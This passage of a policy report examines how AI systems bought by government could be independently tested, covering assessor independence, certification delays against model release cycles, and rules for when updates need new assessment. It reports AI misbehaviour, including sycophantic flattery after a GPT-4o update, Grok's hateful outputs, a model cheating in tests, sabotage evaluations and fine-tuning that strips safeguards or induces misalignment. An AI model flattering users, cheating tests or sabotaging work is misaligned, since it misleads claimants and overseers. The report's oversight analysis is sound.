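Gujarat had many small auditors, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. If only three testing laboratories are qualified, a vendor can try to win over all three, even if it can't choose which one tests its system. Duflo and colleagues also expected the reform to matter less for the largest plants, because those plants' auditors were mostly non-profit institutions with reputations to protect. Testing of the biggest AI developers may be more like the audits of those plants.

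Finally, the law required the plants to have audits, while AI developers mostly choose whether to let outsiders test their models. A purchasing office could make testing a condition of sale, but that would affect only vendors that want government business.

### Who can say no to an AI vendor

Governments are trying several ways to organise AI testing, which differ in who pays and in who can refuse a system.

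#### Government institutes

A government institute can test models with public money instead of fees from developers. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI in the United States has much less. But both institutes depend on developers for early access to models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model.

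These institutes can publish a bad result, but that alone doesn't keep a model off the market or an approved list. CAISI's work for the GSA could have more effect, because the GSA can decline to buy a system. A government tester can still have its own interests, as with CAISI's tests of Chinese models, so it also needs outsiders to check its work.

#### Singapore's accredited testers

Singapore plans to approve the testers instead of the AI systems. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced the scheme on 18 May 2026, and organisers expected to open it in the third quarter. According to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026), the organiser is a subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. An earlier testing programme covered 30 AI applications in 14 sectors.

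According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation will check a testing firm's technical methods, track record, finances and capacity, and whether it can do the work it advertises. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe, and that an assessment doesn't cover later updates.

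This should help buyers avoid incompetent testers. But companies would still hire the testers themselves, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), and the published criteria don't mention independence from clients. The foundation can refuse to accredit or renew a tester, but nobody has the power under the scheme to block a system that fails testing. The foundation will also introduce accredited testers to potential customers, so it has some interest in the market growing.

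#### Britain's roadmap

The UK government decided it was too early even to accredit firms that test AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market but describes the quality of their services as unclear. The department considered accrediting firms, certifying their methods and setting professional standards for individuals. It chose to start with professional standards because the market wasn't mature enough for the other two, and it left the certification of AI products out of scope.

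The roadmap also promised £11 million for new assurance methods and a consortium to develop the profession. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that the consortium now exists and includes UKAS, the national accreditation service. UKAS is separately developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. A professional body could eventually expel a dishonest assessor, as in medicine or law. For now, the client chooses and pays the assessor, and can refuse to share information the assessor needs.

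#### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Vendor | Vendor | National scheme |
| FedRAMP agency route | Vendor | Vendor | The agency, then FedRAMP |
| Gujarat trial | Random assignment | Central fund | State regulator, by penalising the plant |
| AISI and CAISI | Government | Mainly taxpayers | The developer, by withholding access; a purchasing office, if it uses the results |
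| Singapore's scheme | Company that wants a test | The same company | The foundation, but only to testers |
| UK roadmap | Company that wants a test | The same company | Nobody under the roadmap itself |

None of the AI schemes yet combines independent payment of testers with the power to refuse a product. A purchasing office could do so by charging each applicant a fee, assigning a qualified laboratory at random and paying it from the pooled fees. Repeating one in five audits would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per applicant, at the cost Brundage and colleagues estimate for AAL-1, their most basic audit. That could shut out small vendors unless the fee rose with sales. Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues discuss these and other ways to fund audits but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence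 on how well they work.

Someone also has to decide what the laboratories test. Anderson and Fuloria describe US standards that required high-security locks to resist picking for a set time. The standards left out "bumping", in which a burglar inserts a cut-down key and taps it with a soft hammer, although this opened most high-security locks on the market. In effect, the lock makers had written the standards and had chosen threats they could handle. AI vendors could do the same through advisory groups. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the technology trade association techUK announces that it leads the industry advisory group for Britain's consortium. It makes sense to consult vendors because they know their systems best, but they shouldn't have the final say on what is tested.

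Anderson and Fuloria think that buyers who pay for failures should lead certification. Their example is industrial plant operators, who are liable if a saboteur causes damage and buy enough to make demands of vendors. A benefits agency fits this only partly. It loses money when its assistant approves a false claim, so it has good reason to demand strict tests for hidden instructions. But when the assistant wrongly tells a claimant that they can't appeal, the claimant bears most of the loss, and the agency may even save money. Claimants' representatives would therefore need a say in which honesty tests the laboratory runs.

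## Listing a version before it is replaced

Even an independent assessor needs time, and the benefits office may have moved to a new model before the result arrives. Certification lag is the time between a version being ready for use and its listing. If the lag is L days and agencies use the version for T days, the listing covers this share of the version's life:

share covered = max(0, 1 − L/T)

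If a version is listed 60 days after its release, the listing covers 67% of the version's life if it lasts 180 days, and none if it lasts 60 days. With a lag of 270 days, the vendor replaces both versions before the certificate arrives, so the listing covers neither. During the lag, an agency either goes without the new version or uses it unlisted.

People measure L differently. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covers Common Criteria evaluations in the United States. It explains that vendors counted from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it, while laboratories counted only from signing the contract to finishing the tests. The laboratories' count left out the paperwork vendors had to complete before testing could begin, which took about six months on average and also delayed agencies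 waiting for the product.

### How long an AI version lasts

The table uses the date on which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announced each model. The last two columns apply the formula to lags of 60 and 270 days.

| Version | Announced | Successor | Days as main offering | Covered if L = 60 | Covered if L = 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 451 | 87% | 40% |
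| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | 97 | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 29 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 249 | 76% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 | 31% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | 130 | 54% | 0% |
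| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 238 | 75% | 0% |

The longest lifetimes are overstated. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times without renaming it, and Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name after 124 days.

Developers have continued to release models quickly in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June, then Fable 5.1, then Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the first two versions lasted an average of about 66 to 81 days each. The testing company Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. A new release doesn't always replace the developer's main model. Google first opened Gemini 4 Carbon, the successor to Gemini 4 Argon, only to selected users, and developers often sell a powerful model and a cheaper one side by side. A list would still need a separate entry for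 each model.

Developers usually keep a model available for some time after replacing it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet 495 days after its release and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 360 days after. An agency willing to keep using an old version therefore has a larger T, and even a slow listing can cover part of it.

### How long a certificate takes

| Scheme | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, assurance level 2, mid-2000s | 4–6 months | $100,000–170,000 |
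| Common Criteria, assurance level 4, mid-2000s | 1–2 years | $300,000–750,000 |
| FIPS 140 (encryption modules) | 348 days on average in early 2026 | Over $200,000 |
| FedRAMP before its reform | 2–3 years | $300,000–3.7 million for the provider; $12,000–706,000 for the sponsoring agency |

#### Common Criteria and the Orange Book

The Common Criteria times in the table are laboratories' estimates. A Cisco official quoted in FCW's *GAO* (2006) said that 10 to 18 months was common, that six months would be ideal, and that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. In GAO's survey, 10 of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products said the listed versions were not current, and seven said the list lacked products they needed.

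Part of the delay came from a shortage of people. The number of products in evaluation in the United States rose from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006. NIAP, the office that runs the US scheme, lost about ten of its validators in fiscal 2005 and needed 12 to 24 months to train a new one. Changing the product during an evaluation adds more delay. Patel describes how a new build can invalidate weeks of recorded test results. An AI vendor that adjusted a filter during testing would cause the same problem.

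This complaint is older than Common Criteria. The NSA's earlier evaluations involved waits of two or three years and followed the Orange Book, a US Defense Department standard first published in 1983 and named for the color of its cover. Windows NT 4.0 came out in the summer of 1996 and received its Orange Book rating in December 1999, less than three months before Microsoft launched Windows 2000. The rating therefore covered only about 6% of the version's time as the main product, even though an operating system then lasted more than three years.

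#### The queue for encryption modules

FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. The United States and Canada run the validation programme together, and US agencies need validated modules to protect sensitive data. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that validation can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months.

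Most of that time used to be spent waiting in the government's queue. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a talk from a testing company, Lawlor (2025) put testing at two to four months and the queue at 13 to 15 months. About 15 people ran the programme. They hoped to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026, partly by reviewing some simpler modules less fully.

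NIST made progress on its validation backlog despite losing staff. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, although the last 30 validations had taken 348 days on average. The number of modules in process was 236 in September 2025 and, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), 244 the following July. It had fallen to 182 by 24 November 2026. Of the 174 modules named in NIST's *Modules in Process List* (2026) on that date, only 12 were waiting for a review to begin, and eight of those had been waiting for less than four weeks. The other four had been waiting since 2025, though the list doesn't show whether the government or a laboratory's unpaid fee caused the delay.

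The whole process can be slow even when the queue is short. In *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026), the software company SafeLogic announced that it had submitted a module on 19 May and expected validation before the end of the year. On 18 November, 183 days later, the module moved to a stage in which the government and the laboratory settle comments on the report. A main AI model released in May could easily have had two successors by then.

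The FIPS record is somewhat encouraging for an AI list, because if most of the lag is time spent waiting, hiring more reviewers can shorten it without weakening any test.

### FedRAMP before and after 20x

FedRAMP had a backlog too. In October 2024, at the start of fiscal 2025, nearly 90 cloud services were waiting for a final decision, and the programme planned to complete only 50 that fiscal year. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that final authorisation was taking more than a year, and that a new provider that found an agency sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

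GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) collected the costs in the table from a small group of agencies and providers. They are estimates, and they don't all include the same expenses. One provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while another's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure.

FedRAMP then cleared the backlog and completed 144 authorisations in fiscal 2025, up from an average of fewer than 50 a year over the previous five years. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) gives the GSA's estimate that an authorisation took about five weeks, down from more than a year. The five weeks cover only FedRAMP's review of a finished file, which comes after the provider's preparation, the assessor's tests and the sponsoring agency's decision.

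The backlog shrank mainly because FedRAMP assigned nearly all its staff to it and changed the purpose of the final review. Reviewers now checked that agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, which was faster and less demanding than trying to remove all the risk themselves. Officials linked the improvement to 20x, the faster route that the GSA announced in March 2025, but only 13 of the 144 authorisations used it, and the other 131 used the older Rev5 route.

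The 20x route has been slower to grow. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the first pilot received 26 complete submissions, of which FedRAMP finished reviewing 13. It attributes the shortfall to unexpected demand and a government shutdown from 1 October to 13 November 2025. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity became the first to be certified at Class C through the full process, rather than a pilot, in November 2026. That was about 20 months after FedRAMP announced 20x.

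#### How long ChatGPT took

ChatGPT Enterprise got priority on the condition that it could meet the 20x requirements within two months, and OpenAI planned to finish the "Low" level by early November 2025. In December, FedRAMP (2025) still expected to complete its first three AI services in January. FedRAMP's Marketplace entry gives 9 January 2026 as the certification date, so the process took at most 144 days from 18 August, when the priority policy took effect. The shutdown accounts for 43 of those days. OpenAI (2026) announced the higher "Moderate" level on 27 April, about eight months after the policy took effect.

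GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model when the policy began. If FedRAMP had been certifying GPT-5 itself, the certificate would have arrived 58 days after GPT-5.1 replaced it. By then, GPT-5.2 had already replaced GPT-5.1.

FedRAMP avoided this problem because it certifies the cloud service, not the model. By April, agencies could use GPT-5.5 through the certified service. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that the GPT-5.6 models were added by 4 August, weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous digital attack. Agencies got new models quickly, but the certification gave them no information about how those models would behave.

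For the first AI services, FedRAMP also planned to do the independent assessor's job itself. This removes the problem of vendors paying their own assessors, but it means nobody outside FedRAMP checks the work before FedRAMP decides.

### What to do when the lag is too long

A list of model versions would create far more work than a list of services. If 25 assistants each changed their main model every two months, reviewers would receive 150 submissions a year, slightly more than FedRAMP completed in its record year. Even a well-staffed review team will therefore have to choose among starting tests earlier, listing versions before testing is finished, keeping agencies on older versions, and testing less.

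#### Testing before release

GAO suggested in 2006 that vendors enter evaluation before their products went on sale, and found one vendor that had done so. The White House framework's early access of up to 30 days could also let evaluation begin before release. If a 60-day assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had started 30 days before release, the model could have been listed for 66% of the time before it was replaced, rather than 31%.

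Assessing a version before release is probably the best option for safety, because an assessor can find a fault before it harms any claimant. But developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the assessor may have to repeat tests on the final version. A fixed launch date also puts pressure on the assessor to finish. And the method works only with developers who cooperate, so the assessor would get no head start on a downloadable model released without warning.

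#### Listing provisionally

The FIPS programme offered interim validations in 2024, when the average wait under the newest version of the standard had reached 728 days. Modules already in the queue could receive them based on the laboratory's work. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* explains that they would last two years, with a possible extension to five, and that agencies might not accept them. According to Lawlor's talk, they didn't significantly shorten the queue.

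Every version in the table above stopped being its vendor's main offering in less than two years, so under a two-year provisional listing, a vendor could have replaced each one before anyone completed the review. A provisional AI listing should expire within weeks.

Provisional listing is less safe because agencies may use systems that later fail testing. In the earlier invented example, testing reduced the unsafe share from 10% to 4.5%, but on a provisional list it would stay at 10%. An agency could limit the damage by letting a provisionally listed assistant summarise letters but not change bank details.

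#### Keeping agencies on an older version

An agency that stays on the last listed version always has a test result for the system it is using. If listing took 270 days, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been listed in November 2025 and available for another 90 days, but Anthropic had already released two newer Sonnet models by that November.

The older model may be worse at the work and less safe. In peralice's unfinished test, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated much more often than Fable 5.2, so an office kept on 5.1 would have had the less trustworthy assistant. Attackers also have more time to find and share ways to break an old model. But newer models aren't always safer, as AISI's sabotage and monitoring tests showed. An agency can't tell from the release date which version to prefer, so it would help to run the same short set of tests on both.

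FedRAMP's providers faced a similar choice in 2026. Modules validated under the previous version of FIPS 140 were due to lose their active status on 21 September, but many replacements were still waiting for approval. A provider could keep the old module or move early to the unapproved one, and FedRAMP (2026) told providers to record either choice as an open vulnerability. An AI list could have the same rule, so that staying on an old model would count as a risk that someone had to justify.

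Separate government versions also tend to fall behind in other ways. FedRAMP concluded that its own requirements had led providers to build government editions that were "less effective, lower quality, and more expensive" than the commercial ones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the government edition initially lacks some commercial features. This can make it safer, since a hidden instruction can do less harm when the assistant has fewer tools.

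#### Testing less

A shorter test misses more unsafe systems but gives its answer while the version is still in use. Suppose an agency starts using each new version on the day of release and drops it if it fails. A thorough test takes 60 days and catches 60% of unsafe versions. A quick one takes 7 days and catches 40%. The share of unsafe use that each test prevents is its catch rate multiplied by the share of the version's life that remains:

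| Version's life | Thorough test prevents | Quick test prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 87 days (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19% | 37% |
| 451 days (GPT-4o) | 52% | 39% |

The two tests are equally good when 0.6 × (1 − 60/T) = 0.4 × (1 − 7/T), so T = 166 days. With these invented catch rates, the quick test is better for any version that lasts less than about five and a half months, as most of the versions in the first table did.

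Automation could make quick tests stronger. NIST wants to cut FIPS validation to days, and a project described by Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) is developing tools that let companies test their own modules and send the results directly to NIST. This approach suits encryption algorithms because their output is either right or wrong. For AI systems, automated tests can replay known attacks and count how often stop controls fail, all within hours, but in the attack competition described earlier, people succeeded in scenarios where automated search failed. A vendor that runs the tests itself could also train its system on them.

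The quick test would also leave faults that are harder to detect for later, including dishonesty that appears only under pressure and sabotage that appears only in long tasks. An assessor could publish the quick result in the first week and continue with the thorough test, provided the listing names the unfinished tests. If the vendor replaces the version before those tests are done, their results can still help the assessor decide what to test first in the next version.

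## Deciding which updates need a new assessment

A provider can change an assistant many times between two named versions, often without telling its customers. An approved list therefore needs a rule for which updates require a new assessment, because repeating every test after every change would make listings always late, and repeating none would soon leave them describing systems that agencies no longer use. Common Criteria, FedRAMP, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU each have such a rule, and under all four the developer makes the first judgement. Some recent AI updates that developers expected to be harmless changed their systems' behaviour badly.

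### Updates that changed more than the developer expected

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The model kept its name but became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In a benefits office, such a model might tell a claimant that a hopeless appeal was sure to succeed.

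The update combined several changes, including some to how the model used feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

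The original system prompt may have contributed. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, compared the prompts from before and after the first fix and found that the earlier one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, also said the original system message had unintended effects. OpenAI's later explanation focuses on training instead. A rule that required new tests only for new weights, or only for new prompts, could have missed part of the cause.

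A change to a system's instructions can be enough by itself to require a new assessment. On 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code around its chatbot Grok and accidentally brought back old instructions. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. One of the instructions was to follow the tone and context of the user's post. xAI said, in an explanation Willison quotes, that this led Grok to match earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

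xAI had also recently told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported the resulting complaints on 8 July. With two changes so close together, an outsider would have struggled to tell which one caused a particular answer.

Weeks of testing don't always reveal such an effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that the company added to its coding assistant's system prompt on 16 April 2026. The line limited the assistant to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Anthropic's usual tests had shown no loss of quality. When users complained, Anthropic investigated with a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the line on 20 April.

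Two earlier changes had also made the assistant worse. One lowered the default amount of reasoning and lasted 34 days. The other introduced a bug that made the assistant forget its earlier reasoning. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and lasted 15 days. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, because the changes were in the product around the models. All three changes affected the quality of the assistant's work rather than a safety property, but a prompt change that weakened an assistant's honesty could pass a narrow set of tests in the same way.

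### What controlled experiments found

People heard about these updates because they went wrong, so they don't show how often updates cause harm. Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect because researchers can compare a model before and after a single change. In the two studies below, that change is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary, harmless set of instructions and answers also weakened its safeguards, raising the share of harmful requests it complied with from about 5% to more than 30%.

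Fine-tuning can also spread bad behaviour to unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class.

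These models are several generations old, so a current model may react less or differently. Updates can also improve a property, as ethical training did in Anthropic's experiments. But a vendor that fine-tunes the benefits assistant on claimants' letters can't assume the assistant will still refuse the same requests just because the letters have nothing to do with refusals.

### Minor and major changes under Common Criteria

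Common Criteria has a process called assurance continuity for certified products that change. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) is a version of the requirements issued by the board that develops the standard. The developer first compares the new version of the product with the certified one and writes an impact analysis report, which lists each change, the evidence it affects and the developer's own test results. The national scheme reads the report and decides whether the changes are minor or major.

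A minor change has so little effect on the evidence for the certificate that no evaluator needs to repeat any work. The scheme adds the new version to the existing listing and publishes a short maintenance report. A major change needs re-evaluation by a laboratory and leads to a new certificate. The laboratory can reuse results for the parts that stayed the same.

The size of a change doesn't determine whether it is major or minor. A one-line edit may undermine the evidence even when a rewrite of half the product would not. CCDB acknowledges that there is "no fixed method" for distinguishing major from minor changes, and that a bug fix can be either. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one, which then needs a re-evaluation.

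A recent US case shows how much can count as minor. CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Cisco Catalyst 8500 Series Edge Routers* (2025) covers an update to a router whose evaluation report dated from August 2025. The update included 14 new features, more than 50 bug fixes and patches for 23 publicly known vulnerabilities. Cisco submitted its analysis on 10 December, and two days later CCEVS accepted every change as minor. Nobody repeated the tests from the original evaluation. Cisco argued that its own regression tests, which check that existing functions still work after an update, had shown no difference.

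Many of the changes counted as minor because they affected functions outside the evaluated configuration. For example, the new version by default collects data on the product's performance and use. The scheme accepted this because data collection had never been part of the evaluation. By the same reasoning, if an AI vendor left web search out of the original evaluation, it could later switch web search on for every customer and call the change minor.

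This is still the strictest of the four rules in one respect, because a government body has to agree before the certificate covers the new version. It works reasonably well for routers, where an engineer can often trace which functions a change affects. But nobody can tell from a model's new weights whether it will flatter claimants more than before, so the developer would have to base its analysis on tests of the new version, which is close to what a laboratory does in a re-evaluation.

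### FedRAMP's notices

Until recently, cloud providers needed a federal official's approval before making a significant change, which FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* defines as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. The April 2025 draft calls the old process a "devastating bottleneck". FedRAMP argued that the process delayed new features, raised costs, discouraged agencies from sponsoring services and pushed providers into running separate government versions. FedRAMP also argued that holding back improvements made services less secure, and that no single agency should be able to block an improvement to a service that many agencies share.

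In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers could choose to notify agencies instead of asking permission. The Consolidated Rules for 2026 make this the standard process. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) has the provider sort each change into one of four types:

| Type of change | What the provider has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
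| Routine recurring | No notice | Normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle |
| Adaptive | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services |
| Transformative | Give notice of initial plans 30 business days before starting and of final plans 10 business days before, then report within 5 business days after finishing and again after checking the result | Adding an AI capability that trains on federal customer data |
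| Change of certification class | Get a new assessment | Moving from Class B to Class C |

Providers have to keep records of how they classified each change and show them to FedRAMP on request. In an emergency, they can make even a transformative change first and send the notices later. FedRAMP can require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval before making changes.

FedRAMP's final 2026 rules are looser than its April 2025 draft. The draft would have required an independent assessor to agree before any transformative change went ahead. The final rules only recommend a review, and only if the change needs human validation. The draft also recommended opting agencies out of transformative changes automatically where possible, which the final rules don't mention. For adaptive changes, FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance* had already proposed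 in May 2025 that providers need not consult an assessor.

FedRAMP's reasons make sense for ordinary cloud software. An agency official who spends weeks approving a database upgrade probably adds little to its safety, and other agencies have to wait. But the two AI examples in the table differ in where the data goes, not in how the model behaves. Switching to a model that is far easier to hijack could still count as an adaptive change if the agency's data stays in the same service.

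The notice may also arrive after the harm. If the 2026 rules had applied to the GPT-4o update and OpenAI had classified it as adaptive, notice would have been due by 9 May 2025, about ten days after OpenAI finished withdrawing it. Grok's old instructions lasted 16 hours and Claude Code's word limits four days. But requiring 30 business days' notice before every new model could delay a release for longer than the model would stay in main use, since GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's main model for only 29 calendar days.

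### Change plans agreed in advance

The FDA reviews medical devices before companies sell them, and normally requires a new submission for a change that could affect safety or effectiveness. For devices that use AI, a manufacturer can agree on a predetermined change control plan with the FDA as part of the original submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that changes within the plan need no new submission, while others may still need one. The current guidance on these plans is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

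*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, with criteria for accepting the results, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA therefore approves the tests and criteria before the new version exists.

One manufacturer used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The manufacturer also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

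For an AI list, this is the most useful of the existing models because measured performance decides whether the update goes ahead. If the plan covers a change, nobody has to argue about whether it is big or small. However, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that a plan can include only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when applying, and that anticipating them is often impossible for innovative AI devices.

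Most manufacturers haven't used the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan. Interest may grow, because RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators has finalised a document on how other countries could adopt such plans.

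Fibresolve is also an imperfect comparison for a general assistant because it answers one medical question, and doctors can eventually establish the right answer. The benefits assistant summarises letters, talks to claimants and updates records, and its vendor would need a separate measure for each task. In August 2026, FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to evaluate devices based on generative AI and monitor them after approval.

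### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, so the benefits assistant could be one. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

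A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a change qualifies if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance with the requirements. A provider can therefore plan changes in advance, much as under the FDA's rules. A provider that foresees "periodic retraining" may be able to retrain the model many times under one assessment, so the strictness of the rule depends largely on how specific the plan has to be.

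For most high-risk uses, including benefits, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so an outside laboratory might not see the new version even after a substantial modification.

The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers and authorities therefore have little experience of applying the definition to AI systems.

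A strict reading could discourage useful updates. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the burden of repeated assessments often leads makers of medical AI to leave a model unchanged after release, even though it can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. But an update that complies with the Act can still surprise users. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where an updated system gives a new answer to the same input and even expert users can't tell why. After an update, a caseworker who has learned over months which summaries to double-check may be relying on habits that no longer fit the system.

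### Five changes under four rules

Suppose the benefits assistant's listing covers its resistance to hidden instructions and the accuracy of its reports on its own work. The vendor then makes five changes. The table gives the likely result under each rule, although officials could reasonably disagree about several entries.

| Change | Common Criteria | FedRAMP 2026 | FDA-style plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
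| New weights | Major, because the listed results no longer apply | Adaptive, if the data stays in the same service | Allowed if the plan covers retraining and the new version passes | Substantial if unforeseen and compliance suffers |
| New system prompt | Either; depends on the vendor's analysis | Routine or adaptive | Allowed only if the plan covers prompts | Usually not substantial |
| New tool for changing bank details | Major if inside the evaluated boundary | Transformative if it handles federal data in a new way, otherwise adaptive | New submission, unless the plan describes the tool | Substantial if it changes the intended purpose |
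| Looser filter | Major if the listed results depended on the filter | Probably routine | Allowed within limits set in the plan | Substantial if unforeseen and compliance suffers |
| Security patch | Either, but often minor | Routine | Usually no new submission | Usually not substantial |

The treatment of new weights varies most, from a full re-evaluation to a notice after the update. A new system prompt is the change most likely to go out without an outside check, although the Grok and Claude Code cases show that a few lines of instructions can change a product's behaviour within hours.

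The vendor may not know that a change has happened. If it rents its model from another company, that company can alter the model without notice. Lee and colleagues give this as one reason why nobody can assume that an assured configuration will stay unchanged. The vendor's contract with the model's developer would have to guarantee either a fixed version or a warning of changes.

### How small risks add up

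Suppose each update has a 2% chance of breaking a listed property, such as resistance to hidden instructions. If the chances are independent and nobody repairs the damage, the property survives n updates with this probability:

P = (1 − 0.02)^n

If a system is updated every two weeks, and each update has a 2% chance of making its listing false, the listing has about a 59% chance of still being true after a year of 26 updates (0.98^26 ≈ 0.59). The table shows how this chance changes with the risk per update and the number of updates.

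| Risk per update | 6 updates | 13 updates | 26 updates | 52 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 94% | 88% | 77% |
| 2% | 89% | 77% | 59% | 35% |
| 5% | 74% | 51% | 26% | 7% |

If a listing covers robustness, honesty and controllability, and each update has a separate 2% risk of breaking each property, the chance that all three still hold after 26 updates is 21%. In practice one bad update might break several properties at once, which would make that chance higher.

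The 2% is invented, and the public record covers too few updates to give a reliable figure. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. If the sycophantic update was one of these and the other four were fine, the failure rate was one in five, but with so few updates the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. The calculation also ignores repairs. OpenAI reversed its bad update within days, so an agency checking at the end of the year would have found nothing wrong.

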